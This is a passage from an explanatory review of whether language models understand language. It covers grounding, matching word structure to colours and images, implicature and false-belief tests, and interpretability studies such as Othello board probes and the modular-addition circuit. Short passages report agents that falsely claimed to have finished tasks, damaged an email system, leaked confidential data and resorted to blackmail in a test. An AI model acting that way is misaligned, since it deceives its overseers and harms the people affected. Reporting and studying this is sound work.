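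The philosopher Holger Lyre argued in 2024 that grounding comes in degrees and has three dimensions. Functional grounding depends on the role a representation plays inside the system, social grounding on the system's part in a community of speakers, and causal grounding on its connections with the world. Lyre finds basic evidence of all three in language models and concludes that they understand language in an elementary sense. His view fits Sahlgren and Carlsson's advice to ask to what extent and in which way models understand, and it lets someone accept parts of several theories. But it is unclear how to measure a degree of causal grounding, or whether a lot of one kind of grounding can make up for very little of another.

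### How four colours can find their names

The structural account makes the surprising claim that relations between words could connect a word with a thing. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a learner has worked out from text how far apart four invented colour words are in meaning, and someone else has measured how different four patches of colour look. Nobody has told either of them which word goes with which patch.

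| Pair of patches | Difference in appearance | Pair of words | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | "pid" and "dak" | 2 |
| Orange and yellow | 3 | "dak" and "bem" | 3 |
| Red and yellow | 4 | "pid" and "bem" | 4 |
| Red and blue | 7 | "pid" and "lun" | 7 |
| Orange and blue | 8 | "dak" and "lun" | 8 |
| Yellow and blue | 9 | "bem" and "lun" | 9 |

Only one of the 24 ways to pair the four words with the four patches fits all six distances. The two closest patches are red and orange, and the two closest words are "pid" and "dak", so those words must name red and orange in some order. The next closest patches are orange and yellow, and the next closest words are "dak" and "bem". Orange and "dak" each appear in both pairs, so "dak" means orange. "Pid" therefore means red and "bem" means yellow, which leaves "lun" for blue.

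This works because the distances are uneven. Suppose instead that the four colours are red, yellow, green and blue, placed in that order around the corners of a square. Each colour is equally far from its two neighbours and somewhat farther from the colour opposite. Turning the square or flipping it over changes none of these distances, so 8 of the 24 pairings fit equally well, and any word could still mean red. If the learner then sees an example of which word means red, the opposite word must mean green, but the other two could still be swapped. A second example, for yellow, settles the rest. So when a structure is symmetrical, a learner who knows the relations still needs some examples, but fewer than one for each word.

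Real colours are not so symmetrical. The most vivid yellow, for instance, is much lighter than the most vivid blue. But real measurements are inexact, and a wrong pairing can fit almost as well as the right one. If a learner swapped "pid" and "dak" in the table, four of the six distances would be wrong, but each by only 1.

The example also works only if we assume that the four words are about these four patches. Someone could hang four lamps in a hall at the same distances from one another, and the words would fit the lamps just as well. The mathematician Max Newman made a more general objection in 1928. Given enough objects, we can always define a relation among them with any structure we like, so a match in structure is almost no evidence of what the symbols stand for. Søgaard replies that we can't choose the relation freely with language models, because the distances between vectors are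 measured in a fixed way. That rules out relations invented to fit, but not the lamps. An accidental match is far less likely in a structure with thousands of words.

Even a perfect match would not be enough to make words refer to things. Similarity runs in both directions, so the patches also match the words, but they are not about the words. Søgaard therefore adds a condition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that the match must help explain why the system succeeds. Søgaard cites studies in which models performed better if their structure more closely matched that of other languages or databases of facts. These results fit the condition, although a better model might also acquire a closer match that does not help explain its success.

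### Matching text with sight

In an early experiment from 2021, also on colour, Mostafa Abdou, Søgaard and colleagues compared the vectors that models trained on text gave to colour words with the positions of the colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly reflect how different two colours look to people. One method compared the pattern of distances among the words with the pattern among the colours, as in the example above. The other tested whether a simple mathematical mapping could carry the words' vectors to the right places in the colour space. Both methods showed a significant correspondence, which was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. This was evidence that text preserves some of the structure of colour perception, though the second method uses known pairs of words and colours to fit the mapping.

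*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews many later experiments, including some that match words with pictures using few or no known pairs. Aho and colleagues gave a program a small set of words already paired with images, then had it pair two new words with two new images. The program chose the pairing in which the new words' relations to the known words best matched the new images' relations to the known images. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83, while guessing would have been right half the time. The program did better when the known pairs were ones that children tend to learn early than when they were random.

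Schnaus and colleagues matched words to pictures without using any known pairs. They took the similarities among words in a language model and the similarities among pictures in a vision model, and looked for the pairing that made the two sets agree best. Ten categories can be paired with ten names in about 3.6 million ways, few enough for a computer to check them all, and in the best case every category got the right name. They then used a faster method to name the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of things, including birds, ships and trucks. It named 51.1% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

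These results are hard to explain if the relations between words in text have nothing to do with how things look. However, Schnaus and colleagues chose the categories to be matched, and a learner that has only text would not know that "truck" belongs with one of ten groups of pictures. The similarities between two systems may also come partly from how people built them. Aho and colleagues used the same technique, GloVe, to produce the vectors for both words and images, and Ramidi and Scharp warn that such techniques might create some of the structure that researchers seem to discover. Ramidi and Scharp also reject the suggestion that shared structure reveals some deeper reality, because human brains and life on Earth have shaped all the data.

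Other matches in the review are much weaker. When people listened to stories, the patterns in their brain waves correlated with those in ELMo, a 2018 language model, at about 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match.

Søgaard also relies on experiments in which programs built bilingual dictionaries by matching the structures of two languages, without any translated examples. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned nothing about reference. But a learner with two of Harnad's dictionaries, one Chinese and one Hungarian, might match their structures to find out which Hungarian word goes with each Chinese word, and still not know what either word is about. Matching words with pictures is better evidence of reference, because cameras make pictures from the things themselves. Søgaard calls a link to another representation of the world "weak reference" and a link to the world itself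 "strong reference", and claims evidence only for the weak kind.

In all of these experiments, a researcher connected the text model to the pictures. The text model's structure would make it easy to learn what strawberries look like, but the model could not pick one out until someone connected it to a camera. That structure is a large head start towards referential understanding, but someone who thinks of understanding as an ability will not count it as understanding.

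### What pictures, sound and bodies add

Developers now usually provide that connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one common method, in which developers train a model to predict whether a picture and a caption belong together. Pictures and sentences with related content end up close together in a single vector space. Developers can do the same with recordings, so that the sound of barking ends up near the word "dog". The training data contain millions of pairs, so nobody has to work out from distances alone which word goes with which thing.

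A system trained in this way can count the jumping dogs in a photograph. Bender and Koller's argument does not cover such a system, and the inferential-role position does not describe it. Harnad proposed something rather similar, with networks that learn to connect names with what the senses receive. One of his tests was whether a system could tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, and one can give that test to a model with a camera.

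Searle's reply about the robot would apply to these systems too. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) sums it up as "just more Chinese". Lyre's *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) argues that the whole debate about the Chinese room comes down to how reference can be grounded. If so, no added input could meet Searle's standard for grounding, since whatever enters the room is one more thing for the man to process.

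Adding pictures changes little on Mandelkern and Linzen's view, because they think the words of a model trained only on text could already refer to things in the world. Baggio and Murphy's point about "here" seems weaker for a robot, which has a location, but they would still require the robot to have intentions and humanlike concepts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that reference depends on whether success in the world shaped the model's internal states, and that pictures and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A model that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels if nothing in its training rewarded it for tracking the things in front of the camera. Similarly, if engineers attach a language model to a robot but a separate program moves the arms, the movement does not help the model's words refer to things.

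They think newer robot systems come closer to this. Developers train Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models on images, language, the position of the robot's own body and records of movements. Training then preserves some of a model's internal states because they help the robot do the right thing, such as closing its gripper around the strawberry and not the cherry next to it.

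Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the contents of such states may not match human concepts. A robot might reliably fetch strawberries while tracking anything red, pointed and covered in dots. Its mistake would become apparent only if someone asked it for a white strawberry or left a strawberry-shaped eraser on the table.

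## Speakers' intentions and action

Social and performative understanding both concern the effect that a speaker wants an utterance to have. When someone remarks that the fruit bowl is empty, a robot needs social understanding to recognise that the remark is a request, and performative understanding to fill the bowl. A robot that can reliably tell a strawberry from an eraser may still lack one or both.

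### Reading between the lines

Suppose an employer asks for a reference for Sarah, and her former manager's letter says only that she was always on time. The letter contains no criticism, yet most readers will take it as a warning. They assume the manager is trying to be helpful, knows how well Sarah worked, and would have praised her work if it had been good. Since the letter praises only her punctuality, the manager probably had nothing better to say. Grice used the term "implicature" for a message that a speaker conveys in this way without stating it. Van Duijn and colleagues give a spoken version of this example. They suggest that models are at a disadvantage with implicatures because they often can't see or hear the situation and don't remember earlier conversations.

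A writer can withdraw an implicature, unlike an entailment, without contradiction. If the letter goes on to call Sarah the best engineer the firm ever had, it is no longer a warning. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested models on this in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*. They collected 271 short passages that imply something, each with a follow-up remark that withdraws or weakens the implied message, and asked models whether the message was true with and without the follow-up. The table shows how often people and the best-scoring model accepted the message without the follow-up.

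| Source | Example | Implied message | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks with "some" | "Some places nail them for tax" | Not all places do | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Newspaper articles | After much research on the Fuji apple, there are strains that age as well as Granny apples | Fuji apples last as long as Granny apples | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Invented dialogues | Bo offers to help, and Aya says that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks | Bo could help by buying the drinks | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 with reasoning) |
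| Telephone conversations | "We're close to the golf course" | They play golf near their home | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect score on "some" means little, because Llama 3.3 also scored 100% when the researchers removed the remark and asked only whether the message was true. A sentence like "Not all places nail them for tax" is likely to be true regardless of what anyone has said.

On the telephone conversations, every model except Llama 3.3 did worse than chance. But the right answer was always "true", so a model that always said "true" would have had a perfect score. The low scores mean that the models tended to reject the implied message. That may just be caution, since people who live near a golf course don't necessarily play golf. The human participants also had an easier standard to meet: they rated how likely the message was on a scale from 1 to 7, and Spinoso-Di Piano and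 colleagues counted them as recognising it if their ratings were above their own average.

The follow-up remarks allow a fairer comparison, because people and models only had to judge the message less likely than before. In the telephone conversations, people did so in 92% of cases and the best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, in 84%. This measure may still have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because the researchers estimated those models' probabilities from ten answers to each question, and an estimate could not fall any further if all ten answers were already "false". Models are probably still worse than people at following hints in real conversation, but by less than the gap in the table.

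Irony requires a similar inference. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) includes a story about a boy who is cleaning the kitchen when a pack of flour falls out of a cabinet and bursts. His father walks in and exclaims how clean everything is. Claude with reasoning on and Grok-3-mini both considered sarcasm but concluded that the father hadn't noticed the flour. They scored 0.83 out of 1 on the sarcasm stories, while GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude without reasoning got full marks. All five models got full marks on stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings. There were only a few stories of each kind, and the researchers did not test people on them. On some tests from the same set, however, most models of 2023 had done worse than children aged 7 to 10.

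Results in English may not carry over to other cultures. Persian speakers practise a ritual politeness called taarof, in which a taxi driver may refuse payment and expect the passenger to insist. A model that takes the refusal literally understands the words but misses what the driver wants. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which leading models scored over 40% lower than native speakers in situations that called for taarof. Of one model's responses, 84.5% counted as polite on a standard measure, but only 41.7% were culturally appropriate.

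### Keeping track of what people believe

To work out what someone means, a hearer often has to consider what that person knows. The letter about Sarah is a warning only if the manager knew how well she worked. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to keep track of other people's beliefs, wishes and intentions. They often test this ability with a false-belief story.

In the best-known example, Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother moves it to a green one. Children are asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he gets home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know that the chocolate has moved. According to van Duijn and colleagues, none of the children aged 3 to 4 in the original 1983 study got this right, compared with 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9.

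In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed tests of this kind, and that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But the classic stories and their answers are widely available on the internet. The same year, Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories that reversed the right answer. Keller and Eisenmann describe a story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 solved many of the original stories but failed the altered versions.

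De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case newer models had seen his stories in training. In one, Jake finds toys in a see-through box labelled "nike shoes". GPT-5, R1 and Claude with reasoning correctly answered that Jake would know there were toys inside. In another, Jake puts the toys in the box and writes the misleading label himself. Claude without reasoning answered that he would believe the box contained shoes, but corrected its answer when the researchers asked why.

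All the models failed one of the new stories. Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is out, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase. Adu then comes back into the room. The models answered that he would look on the chest, but the researchers' answer is the suitcase, because he can see the flower there. They suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the room. The item is not very good, though, because the story states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a person might also say "the chest", and the researchers did not try it on people. Claude's reasoning summary is more revealing than its answer, because it shows that Claude identified the story as "a classic false belief task" and then applied the usual solution.

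De Haan and colleagues reproduce benchmark results from 2025 that provide better evidence of this habit. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, answered 99.5% of questions about false beliefs correctly, but only 28.5% of questions about characters whose beliefs were true. A system that assumed every character was mistaken would score 100% on the first kind of question and 0% on the second. GPT-4o had the opposite tendency, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. A high score on false-belief stories is therefore weak evidence unless the model also does well on similar stories in which nobody is mistaken.

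De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly makes models more reliable at something they could already do. The effect may not be general, since van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which accuracy on such tests tended to fall as the reasoning got longer. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) adds that much of the earlier research drew general conclusions from a few models whose inner workings are not public.

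Researchers also disagree about what passing a test would show. In the 2022 essay *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, Trott points out that people who rule out understanding in advance have to treat any test that a model passes as a bad test, even one that psychologists accept for children. People who go by behaviour have to say how many tests are enough, and whether a model that passes has beliefs of its own. Trott leans towards judging by behaviour, using many different tests. On that approach, the newer models' success with the see-through box is some evidence that they can work out what a character has seen, but not that they have all the other abilities that a six-year-old who can do this usually has.

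### Turning goals into actions

A system can predict what someone will do and still fail to act on the prediction. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a game in which two players want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. People who play it repeatedly usually learn to take turns. GPT-4 could predict the alternation when researchers asked what the other player would do, but when it played, it kept choosing the concert its player preferred. It did better when it had to predict the other player's choice before making its own.

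Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested this kind of action. They gave models goals in words and let them move characters and objects around a simulated building, step by step. A goal might be that Liam believes the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model could send Liam to the kitchen while the machine was there, then send him out and move the machine to the lobby. If it moved the machine in front of Liam, it would fail. Some goals were about what one character believed about another's beliefs, and some tasks combined two or three goals.

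For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the goals had already been achieved and asked the models what was where and who believed what. Their counts for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs give these success rates:

| Model | Achieved every goal by acting | Answered every question about the story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
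| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

The 40 human participants did better than every model except GPT-5, although their lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically significant. The comparison is approximate, because people used a mouse while the models issued commands, and because Slater and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two easy practice tasks. GPT-5's success rate varied more than people's did between settings, such as a hotel or a wedding reception. Across all the tasks, the standard deviation between settings was about five percentage points for GPT-5 and about one for people. Slater and colleagues think this may mean that models rely more than people do on associations between words.

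This is good evidence of performative understanding in a very simple world. GPT-5 had to work out from a description what counted as success and find a series of actions that achieved it. But the characters always obeyed when someone repeatedly sent them from room to room, and they never considered that person's reasons.

### What a failed action shows

In 172 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question about the story correctly but failed to achieve the goals by acting. It could evidently keep track of the beliefs in those stories, so it most likely failed because it planned poorly. It may also have misunderstood some of the goals, since the questions did not test whether it understood them. In 74 tasks, GPT-5 achieved the goals but got at least one question wrong, so answering questions is not always just an easier version of acting.

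The models in this study acted through software commands, so clumsiness could not explain their failures, as it could a robot's. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the strawberries in a bowl that has a lid on it. If the robot picks up cherries, it may have misunderstood "strawberries", or its vision may be poor. If it drops the strawberries on top of the lid, its plan left out a step. If it takes off the lid and then crushes the strawberries, it has poor control of its grip, which is no evidence that it misunderstood the instruction.

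The person giving the instruction can often find out which of these went wrong. They can ask the robot to point to the strawberries, or tell it to take off the lid first and see whether it then succeeds. They can also have a person carry out the robot's plan. If that works, the problem was in the robot's movements.

Apparent successes also need to be checked. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2026 trial in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had access to email and files. In several cases the agents reported completing tasks they had not completed. Some of the damage occurred when agents were trying to do what someone wanted. One agent, for example, harmed the email system in a failed attempt to delete confidential information. Such an agent may have fully understood the request but not known what its commands would do.

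### Whether a model has intentions of its own

Sahlgren and Carlsson argued in 2021 that a language model has no intent of its own, pointing out that it produces output only when prompted. That describes agents poorly. After a single request, the harness may run the model hundreds of times, and the model's output determines what happens next, including whether a message is sent to someone. Something still has to start the model each time, but this shows little about intent. A doctor who speaks only when patients ask questions still means what she says. An automatic out-of-office reply goes out without anyone pressing "send", but the only intent behind it is that of the person who set it up.

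It also matters less than it might seem that people supply the goals. Employees get many of their goals from an employer, and still have intentions when they decide how to meet them. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave agents harmless business goals in a fictional company, then had the company change direction so that the goals came into conflict. Some of the agents resorted to blackmail. The researchers had supplied the original goals, but nobody had told the agents to threaten anyone. (They had designed the situation to put the agents under pressure, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.)

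The letter about Sarah shows that recognising an intent, acting on one and having one are different things. A model that tells the employer that the letter is probably a warning has recognised the manager's intent. If it then suggests asking for a second reference, it acts on that intent. But suppose someone asks a model to write an honest reference for a weak candidate, and it praises only her punctuality. If the aim of giving the reader a hint shaped the letter, the model would be a candidate for having a communicative intent itself. It might instead have copied a common type of letter without that aim.

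On Grice's account, a speaker who means something intends to affect the hearer partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. GPT-5 planned to change what Liam believed in the coffee machine example, but its success is not evidence of communicative intent, because the trick works only if Liam does not see through it. A blackmail message is a much better candidate for such evidence, since the reader must recognise the threat for it to work.

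Whether the agents that sent such messages intended to threaten anyone depends on what an intention is. If it is a state that represents an aim, guides the choice of means and lasts until the aim is achieved or abandoned, an agent could have one. The aim might be stored in a file that the harness feeds back to the model, and the intention would then belong more to the whole system than to the model. Some philosophers think an intention requires more than this, such as consciousness.

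The model may instead have been writing what a character in its position would write, as Van Duijn and colleagues note models often seem to do. An actor who makes a threat on stage does not intend to threaten anyone. The comparison is imperfect because an agent's email can reach a real person, but we can still look for signs of a lasting intention. An agent that has one should keep its aim when the wording of its input changes and try another route when the first one fails. In the two-week trial, agents complied with requests from people who had no authority over them and gave confidential information to strangers, so any intentions they had were easy for other people to change.

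## What has been found inside the models

A reasoning summary can give a clue to how a model reached its answer, as Claude's did for the story about Adu and the flower. But models don't always produce one, and it can leave out much of what led to the answer, so researchers also examine the networks themselves. In one respect this is easier than studying a brain, because researchers can record every number a network computes, change some of them and run the network again.

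### Features, probes and interventions

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. One can treat the list as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a direction in this space that corresponds to some property of the input. If a model has a feature for furriness, a text about cats will produce a point farther along that direction than a text about bridges. A layer can have many more features than dimensions because their directions can overlap slightly. This arrangement is called superposition, and its disadvantage is that activating one feature also slightly activates any others that overlap with it.

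A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and a probe for furriness had learned the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −2. Activations of 3 and 1 would give 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 2 = 3, which means "furry" because it is positive. Activations of 1 and 2 would give −2, which means "not furry".

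An accurate probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the property, but not that the model uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, adds that a probe may instead detect something correlated with the property. A probe for parts of speech, for instance, might rely on how common each word is.

A probe can show that a model's activations carry certain information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a car's fuel gauge accurately shows how much fuel is left, but the engine doesn't run on the reading, so moving the needle by hand won't make the car go any farther. To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers keep the input the same, push the activations along the feature's direction, and check whether the output changes as it should if they have interpreted the feature correctly.

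### One feature for many descriptions

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sorts such findings into three tiers. It starts from the idea that understanding is grasping connections, a version of the view that understanding requires the right internal model. A system with conceptual understanding connects the many appearances of one thing. A system with state-of-the-world understanding also connects things with facts about them and updates those connections when the facts change. A system with principled understanding connects many facts through a single rule, so it no longer has to memorise them one by one.

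Their main example of conceptual understanding is a Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large stock. The bridge feature responded to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in other languages and to pictures. It responded most strongly only when the input involved this particular bridge, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

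The range of inputs is the best evidence here, because a feature that responds to a photograph and to descriptions in several languages cannot depend on a particular string of words. Another feature, for eyes, responded to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes. The intervention is cruder evidence, because the researchers pushed the feature far beyond its normal range. It shows that the feature can affect what Claude writes, but not how much the feature contributes when someone asks an ordinary question about San Francisco.

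### Keeping track of an Othello board

Many facts that a model learns, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, stay the same from one conversation to the next. Others change while the model is working. The best-known study of how a model keeps track of such changes uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who played on a square is not enough to tell who holds it now.

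In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained model. To check that it had not simply memorised games, they trained another model without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

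They then trained probes to detect from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, but more complex probes were wrong only 1.7%. On an untrained network, the more complex probes were wrong about 26% of the time, so most of the information came from what the model had learned. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The model tracks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

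Both teams also intervened on the model's activations. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc in those activations and compared the moves the model predicted with the legal moves on the altered board, a position the game had never reached. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors by this standard without the intervention and 0.10 with it, so the model was now predicting moves for the altered board.

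According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers increasingly define a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produces the data. The probes are enough to show a world model in this sense, and the interventions support the stronger claim that the representation also guides the model's output. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, so the result does not depend on one design.

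However, the model doesn't always rely on the whole board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. Yet changing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both methods.

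### Good directions and an impossible map

Two years after the Othello study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that a model could do very well without a coherent world model. The researchers trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One model received the shortest routes, another received shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third received random walks. When the researchers asked for new routes, 96% to 99% of each model's answers were valid, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

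Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models' predictions fitted a single map. If two routes to the same destination have reached the same intersection, any continuation that is possible after one must be possible after the other. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. They also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Some of its streets ran in physically impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much better map, so random errors alone could not explain the result.

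The models also had trouble with detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model did far better, with 74% of its routes valid even at a 75% chance of replacement. Vafa and colleagues concluded that all the models were very far from recovering the true street map.

For the random-walk model, this conclusion now looks wrong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside it. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations at least nine times out of ten. They also changed the model's record of the taxi's position to another intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials.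 A separate set of activations worked like a compass pointing to the destination. When the researchers fixed these activations to north or south, the taxi went that way.

The model gave impossible directions because it lost track of the current intersection. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the activation space, so if the signal for the current one becomes weak, the model can confuse it with another and output a turn that exists only at the other one. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the consistency score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

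A driver with a perfect map will also give impossible directions if they are mistaken about where they are. But this defence is limited, because a score of 0.69 is well short of 1 and only one of the three models had the accurate map. In the other two, Beckmann and colleagues could identify just 13% and 17% of intersections with the same reliability. All three models usually gave valid directions, so it was impossible to tell from the directions alone which had learned the streets.

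### A circuit for adding on a clock

Beckmann and Queloz's clearest case of principled understanding is a network that learned to add on a circle, as people do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums on a circle of 113 numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too.

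The network had learned to turn numbers into angles, and the 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 270°, and about −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°. It combines them using two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

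sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock. The network never has to subtract 12, because going past the top of the circle does that automatically.

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer gets a score of 1, but the answers on either side of it, 1 and 3, are only 30° away and get 0.87. To widen this gap, the network repeats the calculation on several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers. The table adds a second circle on which each hour is 150°.

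| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The real network mainly used five speeds. When Nanda and colleagues removed all five from its calculations, its performance dropped to chance, but removing the other 95% of possible speeds improved it slightly. They also found that the circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the network did well on new sums. The training method penalised large weights, which favoured one compact circuit over thousands of stored answers. The sudden improvement came as the network got rid of those answers.

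This is close to replacing a look-up table with an equation inside a single network. If understanding requires using a compact rule, the network understands this kind of addition, but nothing else. However, the task doesn't determine which rule a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn a different circuit, called "Pizza" to distinguish it from this "Clock".

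### Good orbits without a law of gravity

A network can predict accurately without learning the principle that people would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the model had already learned something like this law, it should have needed few examples.

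Its predictions of the force were poor. The researchers used software to search for a formula that fitted these predictions, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None made physical sense, and one contained only a single mass and left out distance. This is good evidence that the model did not have Newton's law ready to use. It is weaker evidence that the model failed to learn from the data, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the orbits may have contained too little information about that mass. Predicting orbits very well also doesn't require the law, since Kepler did so without knowing it.

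Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they further trained Othello models to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the right set of legal moves. Training to predict the next move rewards a model for telling two positions apart only if the difference eventually affects some move. The taxi model also has similar representations for intersections with the same legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues see this as an advantage because a model that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn.

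### Several mechanisms at once

The networks in these experiments were small or did only one task. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes their method for studying a large language model. They replace parts of the model with simpler components that imitate them, then trace which features activate which others as the model produces an answer.

The method showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in several ways at once. One group of features estimates the total at around 92, another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When Claude completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, the words "plays" and "sport" activate features for several sports, and the name separately makes basketball more likely. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare it to a committee whose members vary greatly in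 expertise and seldom consult one another.

A sound mechanism can be outvoted. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies of models that contained a circuit for the logical form of an argument, along with mechanisms that responded to its content. The argument "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" is valid, but its absurd content made models less likely to accept it than an equally valid argument about fruit. The circuit for logical form was there, but it did not always determine the answer. (People also tend to judge arguments by whether the conclusion is believable.)

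Merullo and colleagues studied whole models, separating the weights that matter for many kinds of input from those that matter only for a few. Removing the second group made a model much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory. The model largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. It was therefore relying on memorised material for some tasks and on something more general for others.

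A single verdict on whether a model understands logic or arithmetic can therefore be misleading, because it may be true of one mechanism and false of another that contributes to the same answer. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even a long record of right answers is less reason to trust a model than to trust a person. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can notice and override them, and look for simpler principles that explain more. They also report that models were weaker at discovering a new principle while answering than at using one they had learned in training. OpenAI's unit distance proof makes that weakness look temporary, although we can't tell from a proof which mechanisms produced it.

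### Information that a model does not use

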